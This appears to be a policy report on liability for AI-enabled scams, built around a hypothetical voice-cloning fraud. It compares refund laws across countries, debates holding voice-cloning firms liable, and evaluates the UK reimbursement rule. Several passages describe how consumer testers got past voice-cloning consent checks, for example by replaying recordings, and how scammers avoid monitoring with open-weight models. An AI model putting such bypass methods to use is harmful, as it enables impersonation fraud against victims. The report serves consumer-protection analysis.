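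The law is not yet fully in operation. On 28 May 2026, the Australian Treasury (2026) announced that the government had formally designated the three industries. It also published draft rules and codes explaining what "reasonable steps" means in practice, and took comments until 25 June. Companies had to join the external complaints scheme from 1 September, but most duties begin only on 31 March 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia scams prevention draft code and rules released* (2026).

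Preparations for handling complaints continued into the autumn. In September AFCA reached an agreement with the telecommunications ombudsman on scams that involve both their industries (Libatique, 2026, *AFCA-TIO agreement puts cross-sector scam liability in focus*). In late October the corporate regulator was consulting on changes to its oversight of AFCA (Martin, 2026, *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework*). The codes published in May appear to be the latest versions, so companies and victims still have no final standard for judging a case like Ruth's.

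Baker McKenzie describes a proposal in Australia to compensate victims automatically when they have lost less than A$3,000. This would avoid long investigations that may cost more than the sum lost. It would also favour victims of purchase scams, where payment firms most fear that refunds make customers careless. Ruth's £12,000 loss is far above the limit, so she would have to show that a company was at fault.

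In the daughter version, Ruth's best argument might be that the messaging platform should have noticed a new account writing to strangers under a copied photograph. She could also argue that her bank should have held the unusual payment and called her. The phone company would have a good defence because it carried a short call from a real number. In the bank version, she could add that the phone company should have blocked the false number. Both cases are eligible, but she could allege more failures in the second.

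There is no outcome data on the framework yet because most duties have not begun. Australians reported combined scam losses of A$2.18bn in 2025, according to a National Anti-Scam Centre figure in The Adviser's *Scams prevention starts outside the perimeter* (2026). That figure is a baseline, but it won't be enough to show whether the framework works, because better reporting could raise recorded losses even if fewer people fell for scams. AFCA's decisions and the sums companies pay will matter too.

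### Ruth's two cases compared

The table assumes that each law is fully in force, that the money first goes to another bank in the same country, and that Ruth was not grossly negligent. It uses the same £12,000 loss for every jurisdiction and includes the UK rule for comparison.

| Law | The scammer poses as Amy | The scammer poses as Ruth's bank | Who bears the cost of any payment to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
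| EU Payment Services Regulation | £0, unless a bank failed to monitor the payment or act on strong grounds for suspicion | £12,000 | Ruth's bank at first; it may recover money from another payment firm at fault, or from a platform that knowingly left up the content behind the scam |
| Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework | £0 | £0, because she approved the payment | Nobody in these two cases; in a phishing scam, the bank or else the phone company |
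| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Between £0 and £12,000, depending on whether a company broke its duties | The same, but with a possible extra claim over the false number | The companies at fault, with no fixed shares |
| UK reimbursement requirement | £11,900 if her bank charges the full excess | £11,900 if her bank charges the full excess | Ruth's bank and the student's bank, half each |

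In Britain, Ruth could work out on the evening of the scam that her bank probably owed her a refund. The same would be true in the EU if the scammer had posed as her bank. In Australia, she would have to wait for someone to examine what several companies knew and did. If they had all taken reasonable steps, she could lose the full £12,000, even though the law covers her scam.

Small changes to the story would also change the results. If the caller had posed as a police officer investigating Ruth's bank, she would lose her Article 59 refund in the EU, even though the threat to her savings and the "safe account" were the same. If he had sent a phishing text and made the transfer himself, her bank would normally owe her a refund in Britain and the EU, and Singapore's framework, which does not cover the original scam, would apply.

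### Taiwan, Thailand, Malaysia and South Korea

Taiwan concentrates on adverts. Its Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act of 2024 requires online advertising platforms to verify and disclose who is behind an advert, and to remove fraudulent adverts when they learn of them. A platform that breaks these duties can be jointly liable with the advertiser for a victim's loss. The authorities can also fine platforms, and in May 2025 they fined Meta NT$1m for failing to disclose full information about who was behind some adverts. A Taiwanese victim can claim directly from the platform, whereas the EU regulation gives that right only to a bank that has refunded the victim. But Ruth never saw an advert, so this part of the law would not help her.

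Thailand's broader rule, an emergency decree in force since April 2025, makes banks, phone companies and social media companies share responsibility for losses from online crime unless they can prove they met their regulators' standards. This would spare Ruth much of the work she would face in Australia, because each company would have to defend its own conduct. Her protection would still depend on the standards, because the phone company that carried the scammer's call could easily show it had complied if its regulator required little.

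Malaysia has a similar rule for electronic wallets. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that wallet providers that have failed to implement the central bank's preventive measures must compensate scam victims in full within seven working days, according to The Star's *Negligent e-wallet providers must compensate scam victims within seven working days* (2026). This promise would not cover a victim whose provider had all the measures in place.

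South Korea has proposed an approach closer to Britain's. In August 2025 its government announced that it would seek a law making financial firms compensate victims of "voice phishing", the Korean term for phone scams, for some or all of their losses even if the firms were not at fault. The plan was meant to include victims who had made the transfer themselves, so it could help Ruth whether the caller posed as her bank or her daughter. Before victims had a right to these refunds, parliament had to change the law and decide how much firms should pay and when a customer's own conduct should count against her.

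## The view that AI developers and deployers should pay

The company whose website cloned Amy's voice saw more signs of the scam than any other company in Ruth's case, but it would owe nothing under the refund rules and scam laws compared so far. Some consumer groups and legislators, most of them American, want companies that supply cloned voices and chatbots to be held responsible for the fraud their products make easier. They mostly want regulators or victims to be able to sue companies that skip basic precautions, and few propose an automatic refund like the British one.

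### Why charge the companies that supply the tools

A company that offers to copy any voice from a short recording can predict that some customers will copy a voice without permission and use it to ask for money. It can make this harder by requiring proof that the speaker agreed, verifying customers' identities, screening the text they submit and keeping records for investigators. Ruth can do none of this, and she has probably never heard of the company. If the company bears none of her loss, it has little financial reason to take these precautions, which cost money and may drive customers to a competitor with a quicker sign-up.

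Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) makes this argument in detail. It asks the FTC and the state attorneys general to act against Speechify, an American company that sells text-to-speech and voice cloning. The complaint describes opening accounts and typing in scripts from known scams. In one, a frightened grandchild says she has had a car accident and needs $5,000 for bail, sent by Zelle or wire transfer. This closely resembles the call Ruth received. According to the complaint, Speechify read the scripts aloud in a "breathless, panicked voice" without any warning or restriction. Its marketing also said customers could "clone anyone's voice in seconds" and suggested sampling the voice of a loved one.

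These are an advocacy group's allegations, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on them. But Speechify's own terms support two of the main points. The terms forbid deceptive clones made without the speaker's consent, so the company evidently foresaw the misuse. They also state that the company does not systematically review what users submit.

The argument that these companies profit from fraud is weaker than the argument that the website Ruth's scammer used could have stopped him cheaply. Speechify's cheapest plan with voice cloning costs $19 a month, and the complaint alleges that the company charges for a full year at once, which comes to $228. If the scammer had paid that much, the website would have earned less than 2% of what he took from Ruth, even if she was his only victim.

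### What voice and chatbot services check

In early 2025, the American non-profit Consumer Reports tried to clone an employee's voice from existing recordings. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, covers products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Four of these companies, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, only required users to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew (2025). Ruth's scammer passed the same check with one click.

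The other two companies had stricter checks. Resemble AI required a recording made in real time, but NBC Miami reports that the testers got round this by playing an existing recording from a computer. Descript required the user to record a specific consent statement. That is harder to fake, but a scammer could clone the voice on a less careful service and have the clone read the statement. Scammers can therefore use one company's weak check to get past another's stronger one, which is a good reason for an industry-wide minimum standard.

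Checks on customers' identities were no better. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript opened accounts for anyone who gave a name and an email address, according to Claburn, who covered the test for the technology news site The Register. So even Descript, which had the best consent check, might not have known who its customers were.

The test showed how easy it was in early 2025 to clone a voice without permission. It did not measure how many scammers used these products. The Miami Herald reports that Lovo has since filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy and will probably liquidate. Speechify appears to have added a check that requires people recording a voice to read a script aloud. However, the Consumer Federation of America reports that Speechify accepted a recording that did not match the script, and that users could avoid the check by uploading an audio file. If so, the check gives Amy almost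 no extra protection. It is unclear how much the other four companies have tightened their checks.

A voice service can also act after someone misuses it. In January 2024, ElevenLabs suspended the creator of a fake recording in which President Biden appeared to urge people not to vote (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024). The security company Pindrop had analysed the audio and concluded that it came from ElevenLabs' technology. That recording was national news, but nobody kept a copy of Ruth's two-minute call, so its audio can't be analysed in the same way.

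Large chatbot developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, forbid fraud in their usage policies and have published reports on scammers whose accounts they closed. These reports show that a company can catch some scammers when it runs the chatbot on its own servers, but they don't show how many it misses. Ruth's scammer avoided such monitoring by running an open-weight model on his own computer.

### Four roles with different responsibilities

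The **deployer** of a voice or chat service is the easiest to hold responsible. The voice-cloning website dealt directly with the scammer, so it could have asked him for a live consent statement in Amy's voice, or refused to generate the audio when he typed an urgent request for money. Many companies train a voice model and sell it to the public, which makes them both developer and deployer.

A developer that hosts its model on its own servers can refuse requests and improve its safeguards after release. If it supplies the model to a separate website, it would be reasonable to make the developer pay when it knew that the website had no real consent checks and kept supplying the model.

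Fraudulent intent is harder to detect in a request for text than in a request for a cloned voice. A real daughter, a novelist or a bank training its staff to recognise fraud could each ask for a message saying that someone has broken her phone and borrowed another. If a user had a hosted chatbot write forty such messages and then one with bank details, its developer would have more evidence of fraud but would still be guessing at what the user meant to do with them.

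Before release, the **developer of an open-weight model** can train it to refuse certain requests, but users can often undo that training. Making the developer pay for every later crime would in effect tax the publishing of models. A narrower rule could hold the developer responsible for careless decisions at release, such as publishing a voice model after finding in its own tests that the model was unusually suited to fraud.

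A **business whose chatbot or brand criminals copy** is in a different position because it supplied no tool. In the second version of Ruth's case, the scammer cloned an employee's voice from her bank's promotional video and put the bank's logo on his chatbot. The bank could warn customers that it never asks them to move money to a "safe account", and could report false pages. But posting an ordinary video did not make it responsible for the clone, any more than posting videos about running makes Amy responsible. In Britain, Ruth's bank owes her a refund because it handled the payment. Under the same rule, an energy company whose chatbot the scammer had copied would owe her nothing. That would change if the company's genuine chatbot had given Ruth the scammer's account number, because the company would then have made the mistake itself.

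### Could Ruth sue for negligence?

Suppose Ruth had sent her £12,000 abroad, so the UK refund rule did not cover it, and sued the company behind the voice-cloning website in England. She would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused a kind of loss the law lets her recover. Carelessness might be the easiest to prove, because better consent checks than a tick-box already exist.

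Establishing a duty would be harder. English law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from another person's deliberate wrongdoing, though there are exceptions, such as where the defendant controlled the wrongdoer or created the danger. In Home Office v Dorset Yacht (1970), young offenders escaped from their supervising officers and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owners a duty, partly because its officers had control of the offenders. Ruth could argue that the website also had some control, since it processed every line the scammer typed. The company would reply that it did not have custody of its customer or know whom he would ring.

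Ruth would also have to prove that the website's carelessness caused her loss. When a deliberate crime comes between the carelessness and the loss, as the scammer's did here, courts often treat the crime as the real cause. They are less likely to do so if the duty existed to prevent that kind of crime. Ruth would also have to show that a proper check would have stopped the scammer, who might have tried another website instead. Before any of this, she would have to find out which website he used.

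Even if Ruth overcame these problems, her claim would probably fail because she lost only money, without any injury or damage to her property. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and English courts rarely award compensation for it in negligence, partly because one careless act can cost a very large number of people money. The main exception, which goes back to Hedley Byrne v Heller (1963), applies when the defendant has taken on responsibility towards the claimant, for example by giving her advice that she relies on. Ruth relied on the voice, but she thought it was Amy's, and the website had made no promises to her.

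Under current law, a victim could prove that a website had been reckless about consent and still lose. Parliament could change this by giving scam victims a specific right to claim against AI companies.

### Why EU product liability leaves out the lost money

The EU's new product liability law at first looks more promising. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and treats the developer as a manufacturer. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament.

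But Article 6 allows compensation only for death or personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Under the directive's preamble, pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability. If Ruth lived in Ireland, she could not recover the money she sent to the scammer, even from a company whose product was defective.

She could have a different claim if the scam made her ill. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, and the directive covers financial losses that result from it, such as treatment costs. It would still exclude the money she sent, because the illness did not cause that loss. The directive would also let a bank that had refunded her and taken over her rights bring her claim, but with the same limit.

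Ruth might also struggle to show that a voice-cloning product was defective. A court has to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. The preamble describes foreseeable use, when explaining when courts should presume a defect, as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A scam is predictable but unlawful. This wording may not settle the matter, because the preamble accepts elsewhere that foreseeable use can include some misuse. However, its examples are of misuse by inattentive workers and children, not criminals.

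A further problem is that the directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects, but the original developer cannot. This exemption would protect a volunteer who published a voice model, but it might not protect a business that released one in exchange for payment or users' personal data.

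The directive leaves national negligence law in place. The European Commission tried to make that law easier to use against AI companies in September 2022, when it proposed an AI Liability Directive to strengthen claimants' procedural protection (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). In February 2025 the Commission said it expected "no foreseeable agreement" on the proposal, and it published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). European victims therefore depend on ordinary national rules about fault and pure economic loss.

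### The EU duty to mark synthetic content

The EU AI Act takes a preventive approach by requiring companies that supply AI systems to add machine-readable marks to the content their systems generate, so that software can recognise it as synthetic. The duty applies from 2 August 2026 for new systems and from 2 December 2026 for those on the market before August, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). A company that breaches this duty can be fined up to €15m or 3% of its worldwide turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

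Ruth could not hear a mark herself, so it would help her only if it survived the phone call and her phone or network detected it in time to warn her. The Act also requires the "deployer", meaning whoever uses the system, to disclose deepfakes. In Ruth's case that would be the scammer, who will not disclose that Amy's voice is fake. Any fine would go to public funds, not to Ruth. Still, an investigator could use a mark to establish that a surviving recording was synthetic, and perhaps where it came from.

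### The American impersonation rule

In March 2024, the FTC finalised a rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies. It covers someone posing as Ruth's bank but not someone posing as her daughter, a distinction the EU later made for refunds. The same day, the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, including the "grandparent scams" that ArentFox Schiff's *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI* describes. It also proposed covering companies that supply goods or services with "knowledge or reason to know" that someone will use them for unlawful impersonation.

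Technology groups opposed the second proposal, which could have covered a careless voice-cloning website. Their objections appear in a notice in the Federal Register (2024). Trade associations questioned whether companies would have to police misuse of their products, what this would cost, and whether it would discourage useful inventions. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI, objected to the phrase "reason to know". But the firm and one of the trade associations supported the ban on impersonating individuals, which extended the law to more scammers but not to the companies whose tools they use.

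In December 2024, the FTC decided not to proceed with the supplier proposal "at this time" and kept only the one on individuals. Neither proposal appears to have taken effect. Consumer Reports' *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) asked the agency to finish the rule on individuals and to hold companies accountable when they "knowingly facilitate fraud". Even if the FTC did both, Ruth could not sue the website under the rule herself. She would have to hope that the agency took up the case and recovered money for victims.

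The FTC can also use its general power against unfair business practices, as the Consumer Federation of America wants it to. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The second condition fits Ruth and Amy well because neither ever dealt with the website that cloned Amy's voice.

### Does Section 230 protect AI output?

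American technology companies have another possible defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. This usually protects Facebook if a user posts a lie. It is less clear who "provides" a sentence or a voice that an AI system generates at a user's request.

Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, believes it does not protect a chatbot's output, according to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter argue that it does, because a generative tool is neutral if it depends on what the user types and works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. Senator Josh Hawley tried to settle the question with a bill denying AI companies Section 230 immunity, but Senator Ted Cruz objected and blocked it (Fortune, 2025).

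Bouck v. Meta has come closest to testing the Section 230 defence in a scam case. The plaintiffs had lost money in a "pump-and-dump" scheme, in which criminals talk up a cheap share and then sell their own holdings. They alleged that the criminals had used Meta's AI tool to generate text and images for adverts on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, the judge rejected Meta's defence at that stage, reasoning that the scammers inspired the wording but it was "still the creation of Meta" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). On the same day, he accepted the defence in a companion case, Suddeth v. Meta, where the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the adverts.

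The judge also let the Bouck plaintiffs' negligence claim continue. Because Meta had allegedly done more than fail to act while others committed fraud, the plaintiffs did not have to show a special relationship with the company. This is more encouraging for victims than the English rules on duty. But in June the judge dismissed the case because a federal law bars such state-law claims when they concern misleading statements about traded shares. A second judge dismissed two similar cases for the same reason in July.

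Ruth bought no shares, so that law would not stop her from suing in an American court. But Section 230 might stop her, because her scammer typed every word himself and the website supplied only the voice. The company could argue that the lie came from the scammer. Ruth could answer that the voice was the main lie, because she would not have sent £12,000 to a stranger who read out the same lines. Her answer seems stronger, but no court appears to have decided the point for a cloned voice. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) observes that courts have become more reluctant to apply the protection to generative AI when a company seeks early dismissal.

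No scam victim appears to have sued a voice-cloning or chatbot company over lost money. Other people have sued such companies. In May 2026, for example, journalists, narrators and other voice professionals sued ElevenLabs. Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company trained its products on their voices. Unlike these plaintiffs, Ruth doesn't know which company to blame, only that somebody imitated her daughter.

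### Bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. According to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, developers could be liable for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties or unreasonably dangerous products. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, individuals could sue in their own name and would have four years to do so. The bill had not moved beyond committee by August 2026.

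The bill is a poor fit for Ruth's case because it makes deployers liable mainly when they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it. A deployer could also ask a court to drop the claim against it if the developer was available and solvent. Suppose the voice-cloning website had licensed its model and left it unchanged. The developer would be the main target, even though the website chose to rely on a tick-box and only the website could see who the customer was. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, would divide responsibility similarly.

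Other proposals from autumn 2026 are either broader or aimed at different harms. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That could matter to Ruth, who was never the website's customer. A bill from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy covers hacking by AI agents, not scams, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have also drafted a general duty of care for AI companies that would override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the draft could give victims a new legal argument but take away a stronger one under state law.

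### Most uses are lawful

AI companies can fairly object that most people use their tools for ordinary purposes. Speechify's founder started the company to help with his own dyslexia, and people use synthetic voices to narrate books and dub films. If a company had to pay for every crime a customer committed, it might withdraw useful features or charge honest customers more.

This is a good argument against banning voice cloning, but a weaker one against consent checks. Someone cloning her own voice can read out a sentence the website has just generated, and an audiobook publisher can ask its narrator to do the same. The check would be difficult for someone who has lost the ability to speak and wants to rebuild her voice from old recordings, so a website would need another way to verify such requests.

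Screening the text would cause more mistakes. A filter that blocked every line about a car crash and an urgent payment would also block novelists and fraud trainers. A website could instead hold the request and ask for more proof when a new customer combines such a line with an uploaded voice. That would still inconvenience some honest people, but far fewer than the filter would.

### Scammers can switch to open-weight models

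A more serious objection is that strict checks on commercial websites will push scammers towards models they can run themselves. Ruth's scammer already had an open-weight chatbot on his computer. If the website had demanded Amy's live consent, he could probably have installed an open-weight voice model too. The law would then have cost the website money and delayed honest customers, and Ruth might still have lost her £12,000.

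The Consumer Reports study acknowledged that open-source tools complicate matters but still called for companies to do better, according to Claburn. There is a practical case for this. A commercial website saves a scammer from having to find, install and run a model. Without it, some scammers will lack the skill or patience to clone a voice, and others may make a less convincing clone. Even a delay of a few hours can matter to someone trying to deceive many people a day.

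How much fraud this would prevent depends on how many scammers would give up rather than switch tools, and there is no good measure of that. The benefit will also shrink if open-weight voice models become as easy to use as commercial websites. The objection is therefore much stronger against a costly system of liability than against a cheap consent check, which would be worth having even if it stopped only the less capable scammers.

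Legislators could respond by making the developers of open-weight models pay as well. But a court in Britain or America may have little power over a developer based elsewhere. Copies of a model would also remain in circulation after its developer had paid, so liability might only discourage future releases.

### Large companies could gain from strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless. A large AI company could insure itself, employ reviewers and spread the cost over millions of customers, but a small one might close after a few claims, leaving the market to bigger competitors. Legal Dive reported that, earlier in the FTC's rule-making, some commenters warned that a supplier provision without a knowledge requirement could impose strict liability on "innocent and unwitting" companies.

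Small companies are also a problem for victims, who can collect little from a company with no money. Lovo's bankruptcy filing will probably end a lawsuit against it, according to the Miami Herald. Compulsory insurance would help victims, but the premiums would again be hardest for small companies to afford. Britain's refund rule has a similar effect on small payment firms, though those firms handle the money and can see each payment they may have to refund.

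### Paying only for skipping basic checks

These objections are much weaker if a company has to pay only when it fails to take specified precautions. JikGuard's *Most AI voice cloning tools aren't safe from scammers, Consumer Reports finds* lists several that Consumer Reports recommends. A service could collect customers' payment details, require the speaker to read a unique script, add a watermark to the audio and block phrases common in scams. A small company could buy some of these checks from a supplier, and it would know in advance what it had to do.

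If such a rule made companies liable only for fraud they knew about, they would have a reason not to look for it. Speechify states in its terms for its voice-cloning product that it does not proactively monitor what users upload, and a company with that policy will seldom know that a particular customer is a scammer. Companies would find it harder to avoid liability under a "reason to know" standard, which the FTC abandoned. In Bouck, the judge similarly refused to accept that Meta had no idea what was going on simply because it had left the first review of adverts to software.

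A fixed list of checks would be clearer than either standard, but it would need regular updating. A script-reading test that worked in 2025 might fail against a clone that can read any script in real time. Companies would also have an incentive to follow the rule's wording without serving its purpose, as Speechify's script check seems to illustrate. A regulator could reduce this problem by testing services itself, as Consumer Reports did, and treating any check that fails an easy test as if it were absent.

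Under a rule like this, the website in Ruth's case would probably have to pay, because it accepted a ticked box as proof of Amy's consent. A website that had demanded a live statement and kept proper records would not have to pay, even if the scammer had fooled it. Like a duty on platforms to compensate victims, the rule would matter most to people with no right to a refund, such as Americans who send money through Zelle or Irish parents who mistake a cloned voice for their child's.

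## Whether making payment firms pay has reduced fraud

Proposals to charge banks, platforms or voice-cloning websites for scams all rely partly on the assumption that a company works harder to prevent fraud when it has to pay for it. Britain's refund rule is the most direct test so far. Frontier Economics reported in July 2026 that scam losses had fallen by about a fifth in the rule's first year. The fall is probably real, and the rule probably caused some of it. But some scams seem to have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover, and the banks' own figures show losses rising.

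### How the evaluators counted scams

The evaluation used monthly data that 23 payment firms had to supply by law. These firms handle about 95% of Faster Payments, and the evaluators scaled the results up to cover the rest. They also held 25 interviews, 11 with payment firms and the rest with trade bodies, consumer groups, fraud-technology companies and people who enforce the law or manage claims.

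The evaluators recorded each scam in the month when the victim paid. If they had used the date of the claim, an investment scam from 2023 that came to light in 2025 would have counted against the rule. But using the payment date makes recent months look better than they were until all the victims have noticed. To treat every month alike, the evaluators counted only losses that victims reported within six months of paying. In 2023 this captured about 80% of the losses eventually reported. For the number of payments, they allowed three months, which captured 84%.

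They then compared April to December 2023 with October 2024 to September 2025. They kept the nine months in between separate, because the regulator had published the final policy in December 2023 and firms may have started preparing. Scam losses also peak every summer, so Frontier Economics used a regression that adjusts for the season:

monthly losses = a + b₁ × (January to September 2024) + b₂ × (October 2024 onwards) + adjustments for June, July, August and September + unexplained variation

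Each bracket equals 1 in the months it names and 0 in all others. So *a* is the loss in a typical month of 2023, and b₂ is how much the loss in a typical month under the rule differs from *a*. The estimate of b₂ was minus £6.1m, a fall of about 21%, or £73m over a year.

The result doesn't depend much on the evaluators' choices. The estimated fall was between £5.5m and £7.0m a month when they moved the start of the preparation period by three months, and about £7.7m when they left out the summer adjustments. Ordinary monthly variation is very unlikely to have produced a fall this large.

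However, the regression can't show what caused the fall. The best method would be to compare firms under the rule with similar firms outside it, but the rule applied to the whole market at once. The evaluators also judged other countries too different for comparison. They relied instead on the pattern of improvement across firms and on what firms told them.

### Smaller losses, then more small scams

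Losses fell even more as a share of the money people sent. Scammers took £181 of every £1m sent through Faster Payments before the rule and £116 afterwards, a fall of 36%.

The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700. With an average of 1.7 payments per scam, the evaluators estimated that this meant 34,800 fewer scams a year. But by June 2025 the number of payments had risen to 44,600 a month, above the 2023 peak. Most of the increase came from purchase scams, along with advance-fee scams, in which the victim pays a fee to release a larger sum or secure a job that doesn't exist. The number of victims probably rose by less, because scammers were also splitting large payments into smaller ones.

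Liability gives a bank a reason to look for scams, but scam payments that look ordinary are still hard to detect. One firm described its ability to prevent small purchase scams as "almost non-existent". An £80 payment to a stranger looks like millions of honest ones, and a bank that queried them all would overwhelm its staff and annoy its customers.

The results were more encouraging for impersonation scams, which made up 28% of APP losses in April 2023 and have clearly fallen in value since. UK Finance, which counts differently, also found that losses in both its impersonation categories were at their lowest since 2020. One bank added a notice to its app that shows whether the bank is on the phone to the customer, and introduced detection rules for this kind of scam. It reported that bank impersonation scams then fell by more than 70%.

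Such a notice could have protected Ruth from the fake bank employee, but she could not have used it to check whether the caller was Amy. The refund rule also may not have prompted the notice, because that bank had already committed to refunding victims under the voluntary code.

### Why incoming fraud is the better test

The rule changed some firms' incentives much more than others'. Banks in the voluntary code already refunded many of their own customers, so the duty to do so made less difference to them. But almost all firms, including those in the code, became liable for the first time for half of each refund when they received the scam payment. This liability cost the most for firms that received the most scam money. If liability reduces fraud, fraud should have fallen the most at those firms.

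Frontier Economics found that they had. The table compares firms by scam rate, which is the value of scam payments as a share of all the Faster Payments they received or sent.

| Type of fraud | Five firms with the highest rates in 2023 | Five firms with the lowest rates in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming (the firm receives scam money) | Rates fell by 52% to 94% | Rates fell by 23% at most, and at some firms not at all |
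| Outgoing (the firm's customers send money to scammers) | Rates fell by 43% to 88% | Results ranged from a fall of 36% to a rise of 64% |

Interviews help to explain the pattern. One large bank in the old code had already planned most of its improvements to outgoing payments, but the even split of refunds gave its staff "more ammunition from a business case perspective" when they asked for money to find mule accounts. The bank said it would not have made major changes in this area during another large project without the rule.

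A firm outside the code had a stronger reason to act because it expected its scam losses to rise from a relatively small amount to £15m or £20m a year. After a review led by its chief executive, the firm began holding suspicious payments, introduced new detection models and monitored incoming money more closely. It said reducing its financial risk was "the main driver behind the investment". Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

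The firms' accounts of their own motives, though not conclusive, describe the mechanism that supporters of liability had predicted, including who approved the spending and what it bought. A forecast of losses can also be wrong from the start.

There is less evidence that receiving firms have become better at recovering money once it reaches them. Under the rule, they returned 16% of the value of eligible claims, and sent back at least some money in 28% of cases. Nobody collected comparable figures before October 2024, so it is unclear whether these rates are an improvement.

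Firms also had reasons other than liability to control incoming fraud. Before 2024, members of the voluntary code generally had lower rates of incoming fraud, although the code didn't make them pay for it. Some firms said they wanted to protect customers and keep their trust, and others said scams were expensive to deal with even without a refund.

### Would the worst firms have improved anyway?

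Suppose several similar banks each receive about £100 of scam money per £1m in an ordinary year. One has a bad year, perhaps because a gang finds a weakness in how it opens accounts, and receives £160. If the next year is ordinary, its rate will fall by 38% even if the bank changes nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Because of it, the five worst firms in one period will tend to have lower rates later.

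Regression to the mean probably explains some of the pattern but not all of it. The starting rates were averages over nine months, which reduces the effect of luck, and the gap between the best and worst firms was too large to be mostly chance. Luck is also unlikely to explain five falls of more than half. The outgoing figures are less convincing. One of the five best firms had a rate 64% higher after the rule, which is consistent with regression to the mean.

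The evaluators could run a sharper test with their data by ranking the firms on their spring 2023 figures and checking whether the worst had already improved by December, before the policy was final. If those firms had, their later improvement would be weaker evidence of the rule's effect.

Even if luck played no part, firms with weak controls had the most room to improve and may have been about to catch up anyway. Regulators were already pressing them to check new customers and find mule accounts. Firms outside the code reported about eight new or greatly expanded measures each, compared with seven for firms inside it. That difference is small, given that the change in liability should have affected firms outside the code much more, although Frontier Economics warns that its classification of the measures was subjective.

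The percentages may also overstate how much the public gained. A scammer who loses an account at one bank can open another elsewhere, and one small firm complained that blocking suspects was "endless" for this reason. Part of a large fall at one firm could therefore be fraud that moved to another. Comparing firms helps to judge whether liability changed their behaviour, but the 21% fall across the market is a better guide to how much fraud it prevented.

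Other policies changed at about the same time. The regulator extended name checks on bank transfers to more firms in October 2023 and again in October 2024, the month the refund rule began. These extensions probably had a limited effect, because the checks, which the largest banks had introduced from 2020, already covered about 90% of transactions. The law that gives banks longer to hold suspicious payments also took effect in October 2024. It may have had a larger effect, but this is hard to separate from the effect of the refund rule, which gave banks a financial reason to use the extra time.

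These doubts all suggest that the rule did less than the 21% fall implies, but there is also good reason to think it did more. The estimate treats 2023 as a guide to what would have happened without the rule, but fraud might have grown as people made more payments online and scammers gained better AI tools. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection, says that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62% in 2025. Not every attempt leads to a loss, and BioCatch benefits when banks worry about fraud. But if attempts rose anywhere near that fast, even keeping losses level would have been an achievement.

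### Where the scams may have gone

Scammers can respond to better controls by using payments that the rule doesn't cover. This is displacement, and several kinds of uncovered fraud did grow:

| Type of fraud | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| APP scams paid to accounts abroad | £21m, 3,200 claims | £60m, 11,900 claims |
| APP scams paid to crypto exchanges (estimates) | £59m, 22,000 claims | £153m, 52,000 claims |
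| APP scams between accounts at the same firm | Under 2,000 cases | Nearly 18,000 cases |
| Unauthorised fraud | £709m | £703m |

International scams are the most likely example of displacement. Losses from them were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then began to rise sharply in 2024 as British firms prepared for the rule. Scammers who can no longer find a dependable mule account in Britain have a reason to send victims' money abroad.

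The crypto figures are harder to interpret. Losses were already growing in 2023, before the regulator had finalised the policy. They grew faster during the preparation period but have fallen slightly since the rule took effect. Crypto scams may have grown mainly because more people bought crypto. The estimates also come from only 13 firms, which handle a little over half of Faster Payments. Most firms included crypto scams in the data behind the £73m, so subtracting all the growth in crypto losses from that figure would count much of it twice.

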